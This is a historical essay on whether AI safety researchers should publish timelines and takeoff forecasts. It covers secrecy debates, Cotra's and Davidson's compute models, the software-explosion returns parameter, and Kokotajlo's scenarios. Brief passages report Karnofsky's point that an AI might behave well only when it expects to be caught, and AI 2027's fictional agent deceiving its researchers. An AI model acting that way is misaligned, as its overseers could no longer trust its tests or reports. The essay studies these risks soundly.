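Another commenter agreed with Vaniver that announcing X and Y has clear downsides, but listed four downsides of not having a good public discussion of timelines. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong, and therefore to work on less relevant problems, if nobody outside their group has examined their reasoning. They also waste effort because each has to work out the arguments again and decide whom to trust. They have more trouble coordinating because it is harder to build common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Finally, the field loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

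The commenter added that the first of these drawbacks weakens the case for secrecy, because an idea that is likely to be wrong is less dangerous to reveal. Suppose a private theory about how AGI will arrive has a 10% chance of being correct. If publishing it does harm only when it is right, and brings a useful correction only when it is wrong, the harm has to be nine times the benefit for the two to balance. The commenter thought that safety researchers had no great advantage over thoughtful machine-learning researchers in predicting the route to AGI. Vaniver mostly agreed, particularly with this point. The commenter's argument is a good one for publishing ordinary speculation, but someone who fears a catastrophe may well think the harm is more than nine times the benefit.

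The thread itself contains an example of public correction. Taylor's preliminary forecast gave a 99% probability that the number of lifetimes needed to train a human-level AI would be more than 10,000 times the number of Go games needed to train AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. A commenter put the probability at about 50% and pointed out that Taylor was very confident despite admitting to guesswork. Taylor replied that acting in the world over a month is much harder to learn than playing a single game. They did not settle the matter, but readers could see which number they disagreed about, and it's hard to see how the exchange would have helped anyone build AGI.

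The commenter who listed the four drawbacks also proposed a compromise. A researcher could publish a probability distribution over dates and state roughly how much of it came from technical views they would keep private, and how much from base rates and other general considerations they would share. Others could then criticize the reasons that were shared. Readers might still use those reasons to understand the field better and speed up capability work, but the commenter thought that announcing which types of reasoning had persuaded the researcher would do very little harm.

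Publishing a probability distribution would clear up another confusion that Vaniver had noticed. People may plan for AGI within ten years because early preparation is urgent, even if they think it is fairly unlikely, just as a 5% chance of Lyme disease is enough to send someone to a doctor. Others hear that they have "short timelines" and assume they think AGI will most likely arrive within ten years.

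The compromise still reveals something about the hidden reasons. If base rates alone suggest a 10% chance of AGI within ten years and a researcher publishes 40%, the odds have risen from 1:9 to 2:3. Readers can infer that the private evidence multiplied the odds by six, and may start looking for it. People have inferred secrets from omissions before. Ord describes how Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb when they noticed prominent physicists' names disappearing from the journals. In 1945, the American government published a report on the project and deleted a sentence about reactor poisoning from the second release. The Soviets compared the two versions and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

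### Was publishing the idea of self-improvement right?

The same commenter argued for openness about timelines by imagining a debate two decades earlier about whether to publish the ideas of recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff. The potential harm was similar, since the ideas might have encouraged capability researchers to build self-improving AI sooner. The commenter still thought that making them public was "clearly the right decision", and asked whether Vaniver saw the situation in 2019 as analogous.

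No one in the thread gave evidence for this verdict. The commenter did not say whether anyone had started building self-improving AI because of the published arguments, or what good the arguments had done that would outweigh this. Vaniver's reply expressed general agreement and did not discuss the analogy. The verdict is plausible, since many people came to work on AI safety because they had read about an intelligence explosion, and they could hardly have prepared for a danger that nobody had described. But these people are not neutral judges of whether the arguments should have been published. In 2019 it was also too early to know how much harm the arguments would do, because any self-improving AI they had brought closer had not yet been built.

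Probably no one ever decided whether to make the idea of recursive self-improvement public. I. J. Good had published it decades earlier, and MIRI's founders had no reason to keep quiet about it because they at first wanted to hasten smarter-than-human AI. We could therefore infer little from a good outcome about how well people had weighed the risk.

The analogy fits an overall estimate of the date better than it fits X and Y, which a company might be able to combine next year. It also means that anyone who approves of the earlier publications but objects to publishing timelines needs to explain what has changed. The later argument that the harm from drawing attention to the idea had already been done concerns a separate question: who knew of the idea and how seriously they took it.

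### When the reasons for secrecy are secret

Taylor accepted that researchers often have good reasons to hide technical details of a dangerous technology. She objected to hiding strategy, meaning views about what will happen and what people should do about it. She argued that anyone who hides it must think that the interested public should have better beliefs about strategy, worse beliefs, or exactly the beliefs it has now. People who want the public to have better beliefs should discuss strategy openly and accept that a few discussions will do harm. People who want it to have worse beliefs need a good argument, or the public has reason to suspect that they are not acting in its interest. She added that secrecy about intentions frightens people, and that countries spy on each other partly to avoid the arms races and pre-emptive strikes that this fear can cause.

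The choice Taylor presents between better and worse beliefs is too simple, because a person can want the public to understand strategy better in general and still withhold one part of it. They may also want governments to know something but prefer that AI companies not know it. But Taylor's argument does mean that people who keep strategy secret should have to explain why.

A commenter with no connection to MIRI replied that researchers may be unable to justify their secrecy. If a researcher finds that a topic is dangerous, and nobody can follow her reasons without understanding the topic, she can't share the information or explain why she won't. Outsiders must then either trust her or assume that she is rationalising or lying, and if they assume the worst, they punish her for being right. The commenter also feared that researchers who expected to have to justify every secret would start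 avoiding risky thoughts, which Soares had wanted MIRI's closed research to prevent.

A reply supporting Taylor suggested ways to resolve this. Alice can argue from historical cases or hypothetical examples that reveal no technical details. If Bob doubts her, she can tell Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol can tell Bob how dangerous the information is. If Alice refuses to do any of this, she may still be right, but Bob should think it unlikely, and the damage to her reputation is reasonable. Someone asked whether such trusted people exist, since many of them seem to owe their standing to private information too. The answer was that Carol needs the trust of only two people. That might settle a dispute between colleagues, but a policy of silence towards the public would need an intermediary whom a great many strangers trusted.

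Vaniver added that a person with five reasons for privacy, only three of which are safe to state, will mislead people by stating only those three. The commenter who had listed the costs of silence asked why even discussions about privacy needed to be private. Vaniver could not share most examples without doing harm by revealing them, but offered one about a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst and hides a controversial opinion. The student can't announce that they are hiding it, because that would also be damaging. The student has a real reason to keep quiet, but it protects their career, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a reason that protects the world.

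Secrecy about timelines could make the public too doubtful about near dates, even if everybody is honest. This is the opposite of the bias that worried Taylor. She had written that she would have produced a substantially different essay, or none at all, if she had found the arguments for short timelines convincing. One commenter took this as a sign that sceptics feel free to publish while believers feel they should keep quiet. Similarly, someone who worries about biological weapons will not post instructions to correct a writer who says they are too difficult to use, so readers see only the sceptic's side.

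In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation closely connected to MIRI.) She was told that a real conversation about this among rationalists, as members of the LessWrong community often call themselves, would bring AI sooner. The advice also made it hard to discuss the pressure to stay silent, and she argued that people who can't talk about the limits on their speech don't have freedom of speech. She eventually published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. Soares responded that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him in some conversations. The example he corrected concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not dispute her account of the blog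 post in his reply.

### What the Space Shuttle revealed

Another objection to Taylor was that strategy reveals technical details. Someone who recommends particular care about biology shows that they believe biology is riskier than other sciences. The commenter who raised this cited the Space Shuttle. The United States said that the shuttle would save money, but the figures did not support this. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were rational, inferred that the shuttle had a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when they learned what that use was. If there had been a secret use, they might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't.

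The historical record supports much of this story. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* recounts that a leading Soviet space institute calculated that the shuttle would save no money. The institute also noticed that the Americans planned to launch 1,770 tons a year, up from less than 150. Its researchers concluded that the shuttle would carry experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into orbit and bring them back for adjustment. The Soviet government approved its own shuttle, Buran, on 17 February 1976, largely because it saw the American shuttle as a military threat. Buran flew once, without a crew, in 1988, and the programme ended in 1992.

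But the Soviet inference was wrong. The shuttle had military customers, but no secret weapon explained its poor economics. In the words of The Space Review, "the Americans were lying to themselves". The case shows that a puzzling strategy makes rivals look for a hidden reason, though the one they settle on may be wrong. It also supports Taylor's warning about arms races, because the Soviet Union spent a large part of its space budget responding to a threat it had misread.

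More openness might not have prevented the mistake. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* examines a study that two Soviet mathematicians finished shortly after the decision to build Buran. They argued that the American shuttle could dive towards Moscow and drop a nuclear bomb, but they did not account for its cargo doors, which were on top and could not open during re-entry. American publications had described the shuttle's civilian missions at length, and the mathematicians treated those missions as a good cover for the military ones.

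## Partial openness from 2020 to 2023: drafts, short scenarios and advice on what to say

People outside MIRI also kept short timelines private. In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked LessWrong readers what Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, had believed about AI before ChatGPT. One person who replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) remembered a talk in 2018 hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or were its senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince other people that AI was important to get involved in, but not that the risk was high.

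This is one person's memory, seven years later, of a meeting whose hosts remain anonymous. But the hosts' fear that listeners would take in only half of the message is plausible, and it differs from Vaniver's fear of giving away a technical clue. Over the next few years Open Philanthropy's researchers published a good deal about timelines and takeoff, and some of them tried to influence how people passed the ideas on.

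### Cotra's draft

On 18 September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) on LessWrong, linking to a long report in an open Google Drive folder. The draft had first gone through an internal review, as she recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). Anyone could read the report and run the model that came with it. She asked for feedback, but also asked people not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

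Cotra's reasons were that her estimates were still changing, the report might contain errors, and its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She did not mention any risk that the forecast would speed up AI development. She later allowed someone to repost the note on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The report estimated when somebody could build transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. For each future year, Cotra calculated the probability that such a system could be trained as the probability that training it would take less computing power than some company or government would be able and willing to buy.

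She based the requirement mainly on the human brain. Her median guess was that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and that a model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as many. From this she estimated that the model would have roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and need about 10^13 training examples. Training would take around 10^30 calculations for each second the system had to act before it learned how well it had done. At 1,000 seconds, that comes to 10^33 calculations, ten billion times as many as DeepMind used in the final training run of AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program.

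Cotra expected better algorithms to halve this requirement every two to three years and the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years. She also considered other routes, such as repeating all the computation that animal brains did during evolution, and gave a 10% chance that none of them would work. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and she put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at about 15%.

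Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, posted a long summary under *Draft report on AI timelines*. He removed the graphs, explaining in a note that they were in flux and easy to share in a low-bandwidth way. But he gave the median date, the weight Cotra put on each route, and most of the important numbers. Applying the request this way was sensible if the aim was to stop a graph from circulating without its caveats, but it would not have kept the forecast from anyone who wanted it.

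The draft also had little to do with recursive self-improvement. Cotra assumed that algorithms and computer chips would improve at steady rates before levelling off, so AI never sped up its own development in her model. A commenter who defended Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's 2025 thread agreed that this had made her dates too late.

Yudkowsky complained in that thread that Open Philanthropy had publicly promoted a median of about 30 years at the expense of better estimates. The same commenter, who had some inside knowledge, replied that Open Philanthropy published its reports to advance the discussion, and had also published reports that implied much longer or much shorter timelines. Still, if some influential people kept short timelines confidential while Cotra's median circulated, public discussion would have leaned towards late dates even if nobody intended it.

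### A story that stopped at 2026

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo offered a history of the next five years instead of a probability distribution. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes his method, which he had used for a workshop on writing such stories. He wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, took it as given, wrote 2023 as its continuation, then did the same for each later year. He thought that most authors start with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. He also hoped that concrete stories would complement abstract arguments about takeoff and economic growth, and that writing one would show him which possibilities were more or less plausible than he had thought.

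A story built this way is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each of the five years has a 50% chance of being broadly right, given that the earlier years were, the whole story has about a 3% chance. Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no other story that was as detailed and clearly more plausible.

Kokotajlo planned to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", and he posted the years up to 2026 to get feedback that would help him write the rest. He did not publish the later years. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he said that he "basically chickened out" when he got to 2027. In the story, AI was beginning to automate its own development, and he found what followed so confusing and uncertain that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest. He did not mention information hazards, though a reader who knew about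 MIRI's policy might guess that he thought the later years too dangerous to publish.

According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025), no sequel followed soon afterwards because OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, and his job there limited how much he could speculate in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the sequel, AI 2027, in April 2025. Alexander's account is compatible with the earlier explanation, which covers only what Kokotajlo chose to post in 2021. Neither explanation involves a fear of speeding up AI, so a missing forecast from these years is not always a sign of caution about hazards.

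Kokotajlo did publish something close to what Vaniver had worried about in 2019. He predicted that developers would combine language models with the game-playing agents of the 2010s by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Developers eventually combined language models with the training methods behind those agents, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead of games, so his suggestion would have been a poor guide for anyone trying to follow it. Acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI also told him at the time that the post seemed about right, so at least some of the people best placed to use the forecast already expected something similar.

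His 2026 conversation with the editor Clara Collier about the forecasts, published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), credits him with foreseeing most of the technical sequence. He had expected developers to turn text predictors into chatbots, then have them write "notes to self" (now called "chain of thought") before answering, and then organise several AI agents into "bureaucracies" that check one another's work. He also expected training runs costing more than $100 million, enough revenue by 2023 to pay for them, and useful AI assistants in 2026. He foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

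Kokotajlo was wrong about politics and chip factories. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and thought Americans would split by ideology into groups with separate internet services. He acknowledged that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, though he was unsure how much of it goes unnoticed. He overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories and thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also underestimated chatbot adoption. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, but later thought there were already billions.

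This is a good record, but it covers only the years before the part he deleted. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* should be harder to get right because it goes through more technological transitions, including an intelligence explosion. Collier found some of *AI 2027* implausible, but the accuracy of the earlier scenario made her nervous about dismissing it. Publishing the less dramatic years first gave Kokotajlo more credibility when he published the rest.

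### Davidson puts the loop into the model

Tom Davidson's model centred on the AI research loop that was missing from Cotra's. On 23 January 2023, Davidson (2023) announced a draft report on the model, written at Open Philanthropy, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He made no request like Cotra's and invited readers to play with the model. The research group Epoch AI had coded it and built a public website, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where visitors could enter their own assumptions. In March, the Centre for the Governance of AI hosted a talk on the draft and posted the recording online as *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

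The final version, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), came out in June. Davidson defined the length of takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

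He measured the distance between these points in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute for training as the 20% system, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. The effective compute in the largest training run is

software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent,

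so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three terms.

Davidson first calculated how fast effective compute would grow if AI did none of the research. It would roughly triple each year, increasing 10,000-fold in about eight years. A more careful simulation, which included more of the bottlenecks in human research, gave 12 years. When he let AI take over research tasks as it became capable of them, the time fell to about five years. He then ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median was about three years. The time fell further partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

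In 2023, Davidson's own median for the length of takeoff was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He called his probabilities "massively in flux". He expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a year unless people chose to go slower. His model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Cotra's, although he used her assumptions about how much computing power training would require. He described the work as one possible way of putting numbers on *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which Yudkowsky had called for such models a decade earlier.

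In the January post, Davidson does not discuss whether publishing a takeoff model might bring takeoff closer, although attention speeds up AI in his model. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2023) explains that impressive demonstrations of AI lead investors to pay for larger training runs, which makes progress faster. Davidson called the start of this process "wakeup", and it had not yet happened when he released the draft. In his model, a report that brought wakeup forward would therefore make AI arrive sooner. A long technical report probably had little of this effect compared with ChatGPT, which millions of people could try themselves.

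In an interview with the newsletter Future Matters in early 2023, Davidson did explain what he thought forecasts were good for. He said that a slow takeoff might give researchers years to experiment on systems similar to the dangerous ones, while a fast one might leave them only months. He had the impression that AI labs expected more time than they would get, and he took this as another reason for them to agree in advance to slow down. But he also said that a fast takeoff would make it more likely that a small developer with an early lead would end up far more powerful than its closest rivals, which could persuade an ambitious reader to hurry. In September 2023, Davidson presented the argument directly to a developer in a talk published as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (Davidson, 2024).

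ChatGPT did not prompt Davidson to write the report, although the draft came out less than two months after ChatGPT did. The commenter who defended Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's thread considered the theory that it had been waiting until short timelines became respectable. He or she rejected it, partly because a large organisation could hardly have changed its strategy and prepared the report for publication so quickly. An engineer on the project later confirmed that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was almost final before ChatGPT came out. This doesn't completely rule out that ChatGPT affected the decision to release the report, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

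### Karnofsky on which half of the message people hear

Two days after Davidson's post, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky publicly explained the fear that the hosts of the 2018 talk had reportedly expressed in private. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined trying to make a friend care about AI risk. The friend has to accept both that AI could be enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it too quickly could be disastrous. The first claim is easier to understand, and the second won't matter to anyone who rejects the first. So the friend becomes convinced that AI will be powerful, decides that the right people must build it first, and goes to help them.

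Karnofsky called this way of thinking the "competition" frame. People who use it focus on who develops powerful AI, and tend to favour more investment, faster work and a hard line towards other countries. People who use the "caution" frame focus on the risk that everybody loses in a race to build AI, either because the AI turns against humans or because people fight over it. They favour cooperation between major powers, and less money and more scrutiny for AI research. Karnofsky saw some truth in both frames but expected people to overrate competition. He worried most about people in and around government, especially in national security, because he thought they were likely to respond to a dangerous technology by trying to build it first.

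He wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several important cases but shouldn't give examples. Readers have to take the strongest evidence for his advice on trust, the same problem Vaniver's critics had complained about. The mechanism is believable even without that evidence, because many people can see for themselves that AI is powerful, whereas the reasons it might deceive its makers need explaining.

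Karnofsky was reluctant to see people spread two messages in isolation. One was that powerful AI is important and may arrive soon, and the other was that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how. He thought calling something dangerous implies that it is powerful. People with only a vague idea of the danger might also relax too early, for example if developers trained away an AI's visible misbehavior.

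He preferred messages that gave people a reason not to rush:

- An AI with goals of its own could endanger everybody, including the people who built it.
- An AI might behave well only when it expects to be caught otherwise, so reassuring tests could be misleading.
- Developers should have to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it.
- Research on making AI safe is valuable and interesting work.
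- Companies may have to act in unusual ways and put some things ahead of profit.
- The world is not ready for what is coming.

Karnofsky suggested, with little confidence, that a realistic and detailed picture of the world after an explosion of technology might also make people want to slow down. Bostrom had warned that vivid descriptions could provoke harmful reactions, but Karnofsky thought the unfamiliarity of such a world might make readers more careful.

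Karnofsky had tried to follow similar principles in his earlier essay series, *The Most Important Century*. He chose a title about a whole century because he thought it would interest the people he wanted to reach more than it would excite the people he worried about. He discussed AI that pursues its own goals before discussing how soon it might arrive, and he ended with an essay against rushing into action. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out, since he thought hosts who were already interested would treat the subject in more depth. He did not claim to have got every tradeoff right.

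He acknowledged that somebody could argue that warnings about AI had so far done more harm than good by attracting investment, but he disagreed. He thought that without the warnings the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been aware of the risks or working on them, which seemed worse. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, and he did not estimate how much investment they had attracted.

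One reader, Henry Howard, thought Karnofsky's advice too self-assured and "cultish", and complained that it relied on a long chain of other essays. Another pointed out, and Karnofsky agreed, that explaining exactly how AI might become dangerous could backfire, because people who saw researchers fix that particular problem might assume that the whole risk had gone. Writers also cannot control what their readers repeat, which limited both Karnofsky's advice and Cotra's request about graphs. Karnofsky recommended sustained conversations over viral posts partly for this reason, but a published essay can still reach an official as a single sentence about how soon AI will arrive.

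### What ChatGPT changed

Karnofsky gave this advice about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so even after the publicity he still thought it was unsafe to tell people how important AI was without also explaining the danger. The clearest statement that ChatGPT had changed someone's mind came from one of his readers, Peter Slattery. Slattery had recently begun posting about AI risk on LinkedIn, where people were already seeing posts about ChatGPT, so he no longer thought it very likely that a post about safety would introduce someone to AI's potential and lead them to help speed it up.

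Rob Wiblin noticed the same change in the audience in May 2023. In his introduction to the podcast interview *How quickly AI could transform the world* (2023), he said that AI's importance had become clear to people who until recently had hardly paid attention. Later that year, Paul Christiano argued more broadly for sharing information about what AI systems can do.

Slattery's reasoning is sound for the readers he had in mind, who would have heard that AI was powerful even if he had not posted. It is weaker for the officials Karnofsky worried about. By early 2023 they had probably heard of ChatGPT too, but they would not have learned from using a chatbot that AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in three years.

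## The takeoff models and scenarios published from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety staff that spring, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays about 165 pages long. He thought it strikingly plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027. He argued that companies could then run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of automated researchers, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected the American government to end up in charge of AGI development.

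Aschenbrenner was open about almost everything a forecaster could withhold except technical methods. He said that the loop was possible and forecast when it might start, how fast it would go and what might happen along the way. He wanted methods kept secret because China might steal them, whereas MIRI had not wanted anybody to have them. He complained that AI companies hardly guarded theirs, and he said that his own essays relied on public information, general knowledge of the field, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip. The models and scenarios published over the next two years also gave dates, speeds or stories, but very little that an engineer could use.

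### One number for the speed of takeoff

In March 2025 Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Tom Davidson, by then at Forethought, and Daniel Eth presented a new takeoff model. They assumed that AI systems could do every task in AI research and that the supply of computer chips then stopped growing, and asked whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster. An explosion driven by software alone would not have to wait for new chips, a delay that sceptics often cite, and it would get around most proposals for regulating AI, because they work by tracking chips.

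They begin with a toy example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings are quicker still. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has doubled too.

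The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The speed of takeoff follows from r in three steps.

1. If total effort doubles, software doubles r times. So for software to double once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Total effort grows by that factor with every doubling of software, so the new effort that each doubling needs is also 2^(1/r) times as much as the last one needed.
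3. The AIs do the research themselves, and software that is twice as good gets through twice as much research in a day. The time needed is therefore only half of what step 2 suggests.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or **2^(1/r − 1)**, times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the later ones take the following number of days:

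| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 40 | 54 | 73 | 98 | 296 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 1.4 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 105 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 73 |

At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If the first takes 30 days, the total never exceeds 30 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about 81 days, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good on day 81. Eth and Davidson instead expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability.

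At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves 32-fold in about ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this gain to a year of progress in today's leading systems from better software, more chips and more spending combined. So even if software progress slows in this way, it could still be fast for a year, starting from systems that can already automate AI research.

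### What r might be

Nobody can yet measure r in a fully automated lab, so Eth and Davidson estimated it from research done by humans. They relied most on Epoch AI, which had compared how fast image-recognition software became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers in the field grew. Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

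They then adjusted these figures by judgement. Some improvements, such as better fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't appear in efficiency figures might raise it by another factor of two. These adjustments gave a best guess for r of about 1 to 4. But all the historical data came from a period when available computing power grew every year, so they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

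The tipping point is inside that range, and any of the three adjustments could push an estimate across it. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion was at least fairly likely if nobody prevented it, but someone else could accept the same range and expect progress to fizzle out.

Eighteen months later, Chan and colleagues used newer estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill. The central values for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two areas the 90% interval extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

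Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if r stayed at these levels and nothing else interfered. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months and assumed that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The 76% is lower than the 82% that the formula above gives for Chan and colleagues' average r of about 1.4. The difference comes from a second quantity, λ, which describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. Eth and Davidson's formula is based on a λ of 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues used an average λ of 1.4, so doubling the researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The forecast depends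 heavily on this choice. With the same r and a λ of 1, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, which is still very fast.

### Chips, data and training runs

The main objection to all these estimates is that more computing power may have caused much of the past progress in software. More chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, and some algorithms work well only at large scale. If so, r would fall when the supply of chips stopped growing.

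Eth and Davidson replied that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If somebody could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers might also design better experiments and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

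Whether greater efficiency can speed up AI research without more chips depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Greater efficiency doesn't help in that case, because a lab that can train a bigger model with the same chips also needs bigger experiments. They found too little data to settle the question. They were also unsure whether a lack of training data would limit progress. AI can learn mathematics and coding by checking its own answers, but progress in biology may have to wait for slow physical experiments.

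Another objection is that a lab cannot benefit from many software improvements until it has trained a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson suggested that a lab could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, the lab could put ten times as much effective computing power into the next model and still train it in a third of the time. They argued that if each run were shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but probably wouldn't prevent one.

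Toby Ord examined this wait more closely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Most takeoff models leave it out because their equations make improvement continuous. But a lab has to design a system, train it and put it to work before the next trip can begin. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone near its own loudspeaker, which builds up in steps because the sound has to cross the room each time.

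Software could become infinitely good by a certain date only if infinitely many trips around the feedback loop fit in before it, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. A minimum generation time makes this impossible, even if every trip brings a larger improvement than the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential while staying finite. Ord considers this the default for an explosive feedback loop, although the usual equations almost rule it out, because any faster-than-exponential growth in them becomes infinite in a finite time.

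Suppose that each doubling in the r = 3 example takes one trip around the loop, and that no trip can take less than seven days. The first four doublings are unchanged and finish on day 68. The next two take a week each, so by day 82 software is 64 times as good as at the start. Under the simple formula, it would have become infinitely good on day 81. Ord's argument therefore rules out the most extreme curves, but software still keeps doubling every week, which leaves people little time to react.

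Ord thinks the most plausible course is for growth to accelerate as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast exponential rate and finally level off. He also warns against inferring too much from a graph. Chess programs appear to improve along a straight line if researchers use the standard rating scale, but exponentially if they use the odds of beating a fixed opponent. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for an exponent in a different equation. An r of 3 in Eth and Davidson's model is about 1.67 in his, though the tipping point is 1 in both.)

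An engineer would find little in these papers to help build a self-improvement loop. Eth and Davidson mention fine-tuning, prompting and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model use tools or work with copies of itself), but developers were already using all three. The emphasis on generation time comes closest to advice, because a developer could conclude that shorter training runs matter more than bigger improvements. But developers already had commercial reasons to finish training sooner, and neither paper explains how to do it.

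### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its authors were Daniel Kokotajlo; the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had run a policy group in Washington; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware; and Scott Alexander, who volunteered to help with the writing and publicity. They wrote each period as a continuation of the previous one, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, but this time they supported the story with quantitative forecasts, about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people.

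Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely. The team wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen.

The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of AI agents to develop the next. A research-speed multiplier shows how many times faster the company improves its algorithms than it would with human researchers alone. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 50 in September. In March, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of an agent that together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Yet research goes only four times as fast, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run experiments.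 The story therefore already includes the objection about chips, but the limit on computing power slows the acceleration without stopping it.

In AI 2027, China steals the leading model in early 2027, and the American government begins to work with its AI companies much as it does with defence contractors. In the autumn, researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find evidence that their newest agent is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

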